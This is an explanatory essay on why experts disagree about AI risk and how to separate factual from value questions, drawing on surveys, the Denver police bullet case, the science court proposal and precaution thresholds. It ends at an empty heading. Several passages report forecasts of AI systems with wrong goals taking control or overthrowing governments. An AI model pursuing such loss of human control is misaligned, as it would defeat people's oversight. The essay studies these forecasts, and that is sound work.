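# How experts disagree about where AI development leads, and how to settle the factual part of the dispute

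## The dispute over where AI development leads

Some researchers and forecasters expect the development of artificial intelligence (AI) to end in human extinction or in people losing control of their future, some expect changes like those electricity brought, and others expect great prosperity. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues measured part of this disagreement for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They asked 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical of the danger, for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end of the project, the median answer was 20% in the worried group, more than 160 times the sceptical group's median of 0.12%.

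In that study, an existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. Ignorance of the other side's case explains little of the gap, since both groups had spent weeks on the subject and could summarise each other's arguments well. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the two figures show how far apart informed people can be, but not how opinion varies among experts in general.

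### From capabilities to people's lives

Anyone who forecasts the consequences of AI relies on a chain of causes, whether or not they spell it out. The chain starts with capabilities, or what AI systems can do. Firms, governments and households then deploy the systems, which changes the economy and politics, including wages, prices, military strength and who holds power. Those changes affect people's income, health, freedom and safety, and in the worst case their survival.

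Two people can agree on every link of this chain but one and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose that Ana and Ben are asking whether AI will leave most households poorer in 2045 than they were in 2025, and that each gives a probability for every link on the assumption that the links before it hold. (The numbers are invented.)

| Link | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| By 2035 AI can do most office work more cheaply than people | 90% | 90% |
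| If so, most employers hand that work to AI by 2045 | 90% | 90% |
| If so, total output rises but most office workers' pay falls | 80% | 80% |
| If so, most households end up poorer | 90% | 10% |
| All four together | 58% | 6% |

The last row is the product of the four above it. Ana thinks that the owners of AI will keep the extra output, while Ben thinks that governments will tax it and share it out. They agree on everything else, yet Ana expects widespread poverty and Ben expects most households to do at least as well as before. More evidence about capabilities would not bring their estimates closer. If both became certain of the first three links, Ana's estimate in the last row would be 90% and Ben's would be 10%, and the gap between them would grow from 52 percentage points to 80.

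In the 2023 study, too, both groups thought that AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains would probably exist by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the worried and 90% among the sceptics. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that strong physical abilities would matter as well as cognitive ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

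The links also differ in how well anyone can predict them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 account of how AI would develop up to 2026. They judge his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its social effects mostly did not even get the direction right, as he conceded. A good record of predicting the technology is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict its social effects.

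Experts also disagree about whether disaster requires the whole chain. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many opportunities to steer. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, disagrees about the most capable systems. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he says that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of controlling it. If he is right, catastrophe could begin at a single company, before the public has much to do with the system.

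### Paths, outcomes and kinds of forecast

A path is a course that AI development might take, such as slow progress, rapid progress, a race between developers or an agreed slowdown. An outcome is a state of the world that a path may lead to, and it needs to be described precisely enough to tell later whether it happened. The default path is the one a forecaster expects if no major new policy or agreement changes present trends.

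An exchange in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) shows why these definitions matter. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo clarified that the forecast was loss of control, with AI systems that have the wrong goals "running the show", but not necessarily everyone's death. Kokotajlo also expected this outcome "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies", so the forecast was about the default path.

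Such a forecast is conditional: it gives a probability on the assumption that some stated event or scenario occurs. An unconditional forecast takes everything into account, including the chance that the assumption fails. If S stands for a slowdown and O for the outcome, the two are connected by

P(O) = P(S) × P(O given S) + P(no S) × P(O given no S).

One forecaster may think a slowdown is 60% likely and put the chance of catastrophe at 5% with a slowdown and 50% without one. Another may think a slowdown is only 10% likely and put the chance of catastrophe at 5% with one and 25% without. Both give catastrophe an unconditional probability of 23%, although the first considers the default path, without a slowdown, twice as dangerous. Two people who agree about the default path can also report very different unconditional figures because only one of them trusts governments to act.

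Writers also differ on what the default path includes. Christiano forecasts a one-in-three chance, within a year, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government, assuming AI development continues on its current trajectory without slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt as AI spreads, so their prediction already includes a good deal of ordinary social response. It would be a mistake to compare the two forecasts as if they described the same path.

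People also start with different priors. A prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before considering the evidence at hand. Bayes' rule, the usual method for updating a prior, multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of how probable the evidence is if the claim is true to how probable it is if the claim is false. If that ratio is ten, someone whose prior was 1% should move to about 9%, and someone whose prior was 20% should move to about 71%. They still disagree, though neither has misread the evidence. In the 2023 study, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents. Both observations are true, but it is hard to decide which case AI resembles.

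Most of the forecasts come from domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts work on AI, its risks, its policy or its economics. Superforecasters are generalists who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The two groups tend to disagree about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that domain experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters in a tournament that began in 2022, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much. Which group to trust is not obvious. Domain experts know the systems better, but people who already fear a technology may be more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about a much nearer future than 2100.

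### The main positions

Three positions recur in the debate as it stands in late 2026.

Some expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would prefer it to a team of the best human researchers, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. These forecasters, including Kokotajlo, belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They urge a pause because they think companies are not on track to give such a system the right goals.

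Others see AI as a normal technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its large effects to take decades and people and organisations to stay in control. The view still allows for a large impact, and in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) places AI on the scale of the industrial revolution.

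The third position is that AI will bring very large changes, but will take longer to do so. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

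These positions overlap more than their labels suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and have not tried to attach probabilities to it. A person could accept their median and still give an intelligence explosion a one-in-five chance, as Erdil does. Narayanan also defends their view only until some discontinuity arrives, such as AI systems that improve themselves, which is what their opponents expect. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* names a self-improvement loop, beginning within two to ten years, as the biggest disagreement between the two camps, because it would produce systems able to get past the obstacles the normal-technology view relies on. Narayanan replies that many of those obstacles lie outside the AI systems, so a better technical design would not remove them.

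### Direction, speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the writer Dan Williams (2026) breaks the expectation of imminent superintelligence into three parts: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each part combines a claim about the direction of AI development with a claim about its speed and scale. Someone can believe that AI will eventually do much of AI research without believing that this will happen by 2028, or that it will produce a century of technological progress in a decade.

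Williams leans towards scepticism but argues that the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale. These arguments give reasons to expect slower self-improvement, more uneven and less powerful systems, and more gradual social change, but they do not show that AI is heading somewhere else. The debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo fits this description well, since they differed mainly on the odds of an explosion before 2029 and agreed that either way society needs a plan it does not have.

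It fits Narayanan and Kapoor less well, because they disagree about direction. They regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent and expect AI to remain a tool under human control. Speed can also change the outcome, so forecasters who disagree only about speed may have good reason to expect different outcomes. If office work disappears over forty years, most office workers can retire and their children can train for something else, but four years would be too short for that.

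### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems have become very good at tasks whose results a computer can check. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Many forecasters track the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the best AI systems complete in half of their attempts. According to Williams, the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

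AI is also speeding up AI research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check this conclusion.

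Results are weaker where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates that extend METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Both camps have evidence to cite, because progress can be fast on benchmarks and much slower on messy work.

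The evidence has changed so quickly that forecasts from before 2026 need to be read with their dates in mind. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. Even forecasts from earlier in 2026 have become outdated. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. By November, they and their colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was already speeding up research by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at less than 4%. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but earlier in the year would have put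 it at least most of a decade away.

Changes of that size show that forecasters respond to news, but also that their earlier numbers were weakly supported. The November revision relied most heavily on a single report. The 2023 figures of 20% and 0.12% predate all of these changes. They record what two groups believed that spring, so it would be a mistake to quote them as the odds today.

The first step in settling the factual part of the dispute is to separate it from the part about values, because people who agree on what will happen may still disagree on whether it would be good. The next is to ask experts for the probability of each outcome. A single probability of catastrophe doesn't show the reasoning behind it, so the path to catastrophe has to be broken into steps, as does the path from capable AI to its effects on the economy and daily life. Researchers can then measure which step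 the disagreement comes from, have opponents work through it together, and look for questions whose answers would narrow the gap. Some forecasts can already be scored, which gives a first check on who has been right.

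## Separating factual questions from value questions

Suppose two people who disagree about AI policy could read an accurate history of the next fifty years and a second history of what would have happened if governments had chosen differently. They need the second because a policy claim is nearly always about what the policy changes, which a single history cannot show. The questions they could settle by reading both histories are factual, even if nobody can answer them today, and the questions they would still argue about are questions of value.

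Factual questions include forecasts and claims about causes, so they can be very hard to answer. Everyday language mixes them with value questions. Someone who calls an AI system "too dangerous to release" is both estimating how much harm it would do and judging how much harm is tolerable. The complaint that nobody should trust AI companies is mostly a prediction about what the companies will do when safety costs them money, though it sounds like a moral judgment.

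### Taking a mixed claim apart

People who say "we should slow AI down" may mean a licence for large training runs, a limit on computing power or a worldwide halt, so the claim has to be defined before its factual and value questions can be separated. If it means a five-year worldwide halt on training more capable systems, comparing a history with the halt to one without it would settle whether governments complied, how far the halt lowered the chance of catastrophe, whether less careful developers caught up, and how many people died of diseases that AI would have helped to cure sooner. The comparison would not settle how to weigh those deaths against a chance of extinction, whether people who have not been born count as much as the living, or whether a company may impose a risk on people who never agreed to it.

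An invented example shows how factual estimates and values combine. Ana thinks a halt to AI development would cut the risk of human extinction from 2% to 1%. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average. She also thinks 100 million people would die because the halt delayed cures, and since she counts only people now living, she opposes it. Ben accepts all her estimates but supports the halt, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Carla shares Ana's values and her estimate of deaths from delayed cures, but thinks the halt would cut the extinction risk from 4% to 2%. That would save 160 million lives on average, so she supports it.

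Ben and Carla would sign the same petition for different reasons. Good evidence that the risk is only 2% would persuade Carla to agree with Ana but wouldn't change Ben's position. The number of people who favour a slowdown is therefore weak evidence of what people expect to happen. To change minds, a campaigner has to know which part of the claim each opponent rejects.

### The Denver police bullets

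In 1976, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman published in *Science* the classic demonstration that separating factual questions from value questions can end a real dispute, in this case one about ammunition. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes it in detail.

In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullet because, it said, people shot with it were too often able to fire back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. Supporters said it flattened on impact, which made it stop people more reliably, penetrate less and be less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow points were just the outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. Public hearings followed, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

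Everyone was arguing for or against a particular bullet, and hardly anyone was asking what a police bullet ought to do. Hammond and Adelman thought that this had turned the policymakers into poor ballistics experts and the ballistics experts into poor policymakers, so they divided the work. From the policymakers they learned which effects mattered. There were three: stopping effectiveness, meaning the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire; the probability of serious injury; and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. A bullet's overall score was a weighted sum,

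score = w₁ × stopping effectiveness − w₂ × serious injury − w₃ × harm to bystanders,

in which the ratings came from the experts and the weights were for the policymakers to choose.

Surprisingly, the ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, because both depend on how far a bullet penetrates. Stopping effectiveness depends mainly on the width of the entry wound, so a bullet could be better at stopping people without being more likely to injure them seriously. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested making them equal. The top-scoring bullet stopped people more effectively than the department's standard bullet and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow point the police had recommended. The City Council and the other parties accepted it,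 and the police adopted it.

Equal weights were less neutral than they look. Two of the three effects were nearly the same kind of harm, so giving each effect a third of the weight gave harm about twice the influence of stopping power. Dawes notes, however, that only eight bullets lay on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other bullet matched them on either stopping power or harm and beat them on the other. Any weights would have led to one of these eight. The experts' ratings alone were enough to rule out every other bullet, so much of what had looked like a clash of values was a shared mistake about the options.

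The procedure depended on experts whose ratings both sides would accept. Ballistics experts can test existing bullets, but there is no superintelligence to test, and the worried and sceptical groups in the 2023 study disagreed widely about the odds of catastrophe. Applying Hammond and Adelman's method to AI would produce at least two sets of ratings, and the policymakers would have to decide which to believe.

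### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for disputes in which experts disagree and the decision cannot wait for them to agree. *Science Court* (Jurs 2010) reports that he published the idea in 1967 because he distrusted the usual scientific advisory committee, whose members often arrived with their minds made up and were not publicly accountable. He wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political part, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination, so that an advocate for each side could expose weaknesses in the other's case. The press called the institution a science court.

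The Ford administration took up the idea of a science court in 1976 with a task force that Kantrowitz chaired. Interested groups would propose cases, and the court would choose an advocate for each side much as agencies choose contractors. The judges would be scientists, and Kantrowitz preferred ones from neighboring fields, who could follow the argument but were less likely to have taken a side. The court would publish the statements that neither side contested, its findings on the contested ones, and a list of points on which nobody had grounds for a finding, but it would not recommend a policy.

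The plan attracted wide support for a few months. More than 250 people came to a meeting about it in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, both presidential candidates endorsed the principle, and by January 1977 the plan had the support of 28 leading scientific organisations. But critics attacked nearly every part of it. Barry Casper denied that a court could choose the significant questions without making political judgments. Dorothy Nelkin doubted that anyone could find impartial judges, and Richard Talbott pointed out that people competent to judge a technical dispute have usually already formed a view on it. Others thought that cross-examination rewards winning more than finding the truth, or feared that the public would treat the court's findings as final and that dissenting scientists would lose their funding.

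No full-scale trial ever took place, so neither side's predictions about the court were properly tested. The nearest chance came in 1977, when the governor of Minnesota suggested a science court for a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and the line's opponents, but they never agreed on the procedure, and by the spring of 1978 the attempt had failed. Meanwhile, the Carter administration let the idea drop. Kantrowitz blamed both sides in Washington, who he said praised new procedures but would not help create an institution they might be unable to control. He claimed two smaller successes. He said that the mere threat of a science court had brought the parties together over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their advice, and that a federal agency had used the procedure to compare fusion reactor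 designs. Small trials on university campuses came later. *The Science Court Is Dead*, the introduction to a symposium held a little over 25 years after Kantrowitz's first proposal, describes his invention as one that "the marketplace for social innovation has so far largely rejected".

The Minnesota case shows a problem that better rules would not have fixed. A science court needs both sides to consent, and a side has little reason to consent if it expects to lose on the facts or is doing well without a ruling.

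Governments now get summaries of the evidence on AI from panels that resemble the committees Kantrowitz distrusted. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and whose second edition appeared in February 2026, reviews the research and leaves the choice of policy to governments. The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members in August 2025 and asked it for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. Neither body has advocates who cross-examine each other. When experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the range of opinion, but even careful fact-finders find it hard to separate forecasts from value judgments. The report's first edition, in January 2025, recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw a modest risk that warranted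 attention because the harm would be so severe. The first two opinions are forecasts. The third adds a judgment about what deserves attention, which someone who thinks loss of control very unlikely could share.

### What public disputes about AI risk turn on

Separating factual questions from value questions is useful only if much of the dispute about AI is factual. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Truong, Puranam and Koçak tested this on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series that has featured many prominent figures in AI. They collected 463 transcripts of episodes up to April 2025 and used language models to turn what each guest said about AI into chains of reasoning from premises to conclusions. Two models worked separately, and a third compared and combined their answers. All three agreed at least 75% of the time on every task.

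The models sorted the premises into five types: factual claims about the present or past, forecasts about the future, causal claims linking a cause to an effect, definitions of what a word covers, and moral claims that something is good or bad. They also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unstated. Truong and colleagues then paired every optimistic argument about extinction with every pessimistic one, and had the models find the earliest premise on which the two conflicted. When they paired the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's, the first conflict was between LeCun's premise that people can control AI's behaviour through its design and Yampolskiy's premise that controlling superintelligence is impossible.

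Of 1,118 such pairs, 1,072 contained a real disagreement. For each type of premise, the table shows how often it was the first point of conflict and how common it was in the arguments.

| Type of premise | First point of conflict | Share of premises in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 36.9% | 28.0% |
| Forecast | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Factual | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Definitional | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| Moral | 1.2% | 15.1% |

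Causes and forecasts together account for nearly two thirds of the first conflicts, and moral premises for little more than one in a hundred.

Most of the causal conflicts about extinction were about whether engineers design AI, and can therefore make it safe, or whether it emerges from training with properties nobody planned. On jobs, 59% of first conflicts were causal and none were moral. The most common conflict was over whether earlier technologies, which destroyed many jobs and created many others, are a good guide to AI. Research can help with questions like these, whereas people who differ over values usually have to negotiate.

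The method may understate disagreement about values. People arguing about risk usually establish what will happen before they say whether it would be bad. The method records only the first point on which two speakers conflict, so if they disagree about both the facts and the values, it records only the factual disagreement. Speakers also left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, and the models filled in ones that hardly anyone would dispute, such as that the destruction of humanity is bad. If a speaker privately cared little about distant generations, that would not appear in the data.

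The 1,072 pairs are also weaker evidence than 1,072 independent comparisons would be, because they come from only 69 arguments, each used many times. The comparison on jobs uses only 13. The paper also reports 518 causal conflicts about extinction in one place and a percentage that implies 395 in another, and podcast guests are not a sample of experts. Even so, the finding fits the 2023 study, in which the two groups gave very different forecasts for the same precisely defined event, and different values alone could not explain that gap.

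### When a gap in forecasts changes the choice

People who disagree about a probability may still agree about what to do. Suppose that a precaution costs c, that the loss it guards against would be L, and that without the precaution the loss has probability p. If the precaution removes a fraction f of the risk, it lowers the probability by f × p and avoids an average loss of f × p × L. It is worth taking when that exceeds its cost, which means when

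p > c / (fL).

In the example of the five-year halt, c was 100 million lives, L was eight billion and f was one half, so the threshold is 2.5%, between Ana's 2% and Carla's 4%.

The same calculation works for the medians of 0.12% and 20% from the 2023 study. Suppose a precaution would remove a quarter of the risk and cost 0.05% of the loss. The threshold is then 0.05% / 0.25, or 0.2%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would take the precaution and someone who puts it at 0.12% would not, so their disagreement about the facts determines whether they act. If the cost falls to 0.01% of the loss, the threshold falls to 0.04% and both would act.

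With f at one quarter, both act if the precaution costs less than 0.0003 of the loss, and neither acts if it costs more than 0.05 of the loss, so the gap between their probabilities matters only between those two costs. If the loss were worth a hundred years of world output, that range would run from 3% of one year's output to five years' output. A serious slowdown could well fall inside it. Many cheaper measures, such as paying for more safety tests, would probably fall below it, and governments could adopt those without waiting for the experts to agree.

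The formula contains value judgments. The size of L depends on whether we count only the living or their possible descendants as well. If including descendants makes the loss ten times as large, a precaution that costs 0.0005 of the smaller loss has a threshold of 0.02% instead of 0.2%, and the person at 0.12% now favours it with the same forecast. The cost c also involves values, since it may include cures that arrive late or restrictions on what people may build. Comparing averages is a choice too, because some people would accept a sacrifice larger than the average loss to avoid a disaster that nobody could undo.

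The fraction f, on the other hand, is a forecast, and people who disagree about p will often disagree about f as well. Someone who expects a halt in one country to give less careful developers elsewhere the lead may think f is negative, and would then reject the halt however high the risk. Two people should check that they agree on what the precaution would do before they argue about the probability of catastrophe.

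### Whether scientists can leave values out

Hammond and Adelman's method and the science court both assume that experts can do their part of the work without making value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they cannot. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner wrote that we would want much more confidence that a toxic ingredient in a drug is below the lethal dose than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that a scientist whose job includes accepting hypotheses must also make value judgments.

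A science court's verdict may depend on which side has to prove its case, because it is hard to demonstrate that something has no effect. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, illustrates this with an imagined dispute over whether drinking five gallons of apple juice a year harms people. Similarly, one person may say that nobody has shown advanced AI to be dangerous, and another that nobody has shown it to be safe. Both statements can be true. The two people disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, which depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

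Richard Jeffrey, also a philosopher, answered Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let the people who must act combine that probability with their own values. He pointed out that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions. Whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus matters more if doctors will give it to children than if vets will give it to pets, so no single standard of proof would suit both uses, but the same probability could inform both. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and so must again have judged the evidence sufficient. Jeffrey has the better argument, since a person can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a hypothesis about it, much as a bookmaker can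 quote odds.

The philosopher Heather Douglas has revived Rudner's side with a different argument. By about 1980, she writes, "value-free science" had come to mean science free of nonepistemic (moral and social) values. Epistemic values, which guide the choice between theories, were still acceptable. Philosophers widely agreed that moral and social values affect which projects scientists choose and what they may do to human subjects. Douglas holds that these values also have a proper place inside the research, because scientists must make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report, such as how to classify an ambiguous tissue sample or which model to fit. Each choice makes some errors more likely than others. Scientists may consider the harm an error would do when deciding how much evidence to demand, she argues, but they may not count that harm as evidence or accept a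 claim because it would be welcome if true.

Her objection applies to forecasts about AI, though with less force once someone has fixed the question. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked forecasters in 2023 about existential catastrophe, they had to decide how complete a collapse must be to count, and they drew one of the lines at a million survivors. That choice reflects a view of what is worth worrying about. Yet a forecaster who disagrees with the line can still estimate the chance of crossing it, and other researchers can ask about a different one. Jeffrey's advice is therefore practical even if no scientist can follow it perfectly. When an expert calls the risk from AI "unacceptable", a government cannot separate the expert's forecast from the expert's values. An estimate of 3% by 2100 lets the government decide for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

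## Asking experts how likely each outcome is

A government can do little with a probability of catastrophe unless it knows exactly which event the figure refers to, by what date and on what path. It also needs to know whom the researchers asked and how they combined the answers. Each of these choices can make the published figure several times higher or lower, even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

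### One forecaster, many answers

Elena, an imaginary forecaster, divides what AI might do by 2100 into five possibilities, exactly one of which will come true.

| What AI causes by 2100 | Elena's probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies within a five-year period | 1% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, and the survivors permanently lose control to AI | 2% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, but the survivors keep control | 3% |
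| People permanently lose control to AI without mass deaths | 6% |
| None of these | 88% |

If researchers ask her about extinction, she answers 1%. If they ask about the deaths of more than 10% of the population, she adds up the first three rows and answers 6%. For loss of control, she answers 9% if extinction counts and 8% if the question covers only cases where humanity survives. A newspaper could report any of these as her probability of "AI catastrophe". Anyone who compared her 9% with another person's 1% for extinction would think they disagreed, though they may not.

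The deadline matters as well. Elena's 9% covers the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100. If the danger is the same every year, with an annual probability h, the probability after n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

Her 9% then implies that h is about 0.13%, which puts the risk at 3% by 2050 and 0.5% by 2030. But if she thinks the danger will peak when superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, nearly all of the 9% falls before 2050. To convert a forecast for one date into a forecast for another, we need to know when the forecaster expects the danger to come.

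The 9% is also unconditional. Elena thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will impose strict controls on the most capable systems. She puts loss of control at 3% with those controls and 13% without them, so her overall estimate is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 13% = 9%. If a researcher asks her how likely loss of control is on the default path, and she takes "default" to mean no strict controls, she will answer 13%.

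Some researchers tell experts which path to assume. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see how the rest of the panel answered, and then revise their answers. Its 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. Assuming "business as usual", they judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* show these ratings beside the panel's ratings for a world with "pragmatic mitigations", which shows how much the ratings depend on the path. The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), losses of more than $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to privacy were enough, so an expert could expect a catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

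The default path is harder to define for AI than for climate change, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A company that ignores the climate has no reason to cut its emissions, so it is easy to imagine a default path without mitigation. But every AI company wants its systems to do what customers ask, and some work on controlling AI is part of making a product that sells. Forecasters have to guess how much of that work to include in the default path.

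Now suppose Elena sits on a panel with four other people, who put loss of control by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 30% and 60%. The median is Elena's 9%. If the organisers had replaced the person at 60% with a second person at 1%, the median would have been 1%. A single invitation affects the median less on a large panel, but a rule that favours one kind of person, such as inviting only people who work on AI safety, affects it just as much.

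The organisers also have to choose how to combine the original five answers. The mean is 20%, more than twice the median, because the two high answers raise it and no answer can be low enough to balance them. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. They convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability. For this panel, that gives 5.5%.

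The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five is right but has no idea which. The median barely changes with a few extreme answers, but it also doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. The geometric mean gives very low answers as much influence as very high ones, but a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result 0%.

### What wording did to the answers in 2023

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied. Their forecasts are now out of date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but mathematics has since become one of AI's strongest subjects. The survey is still useful for studying how wording affects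 answers, because AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of the same question.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked one group of experts how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A second group estimated the probability of this happening within 100 years, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. A third group estimated the probability of it happening because humans failed to control advanced AI systems. Their median was 10% and their mean was 19.4%, both higher than the first group's, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely.

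Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The effect looks larger in the medians than it is, because people tend to give round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

Medians also don't have to add up to 100%, even when each person's answers do. AI Impacts asked everyone to divide 100% among five long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The five medians were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to 75%. The means do add up to 100%, and the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%.

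Wording had a larger effect on dates. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. When it asked about every occupation instead, the forecast reached 50% in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they noted two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon. The form of the answer also affected the dates. People who named the year by which the probability would reach 50% put human-level performance at all tasks 17 years away, while the forecasts of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

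People with less practice at probabilities can be far more sensitive to how a question is asked. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, describes an experiment in which the median answer on human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage. The median was one in 15 million when they gave odds of one in some number and were shown examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. As Grace and colleagues note, the participants were college graduates, and AI researchers might be harder to sway.

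Critics of the AI Impacts survey have also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part, since only 15% of the people who could be reached replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the median of 5%. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the question, perhaps because thinking about the risk makes people more worried or because worried people think about it more.

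### LEAP's panel and a mistake in its first report

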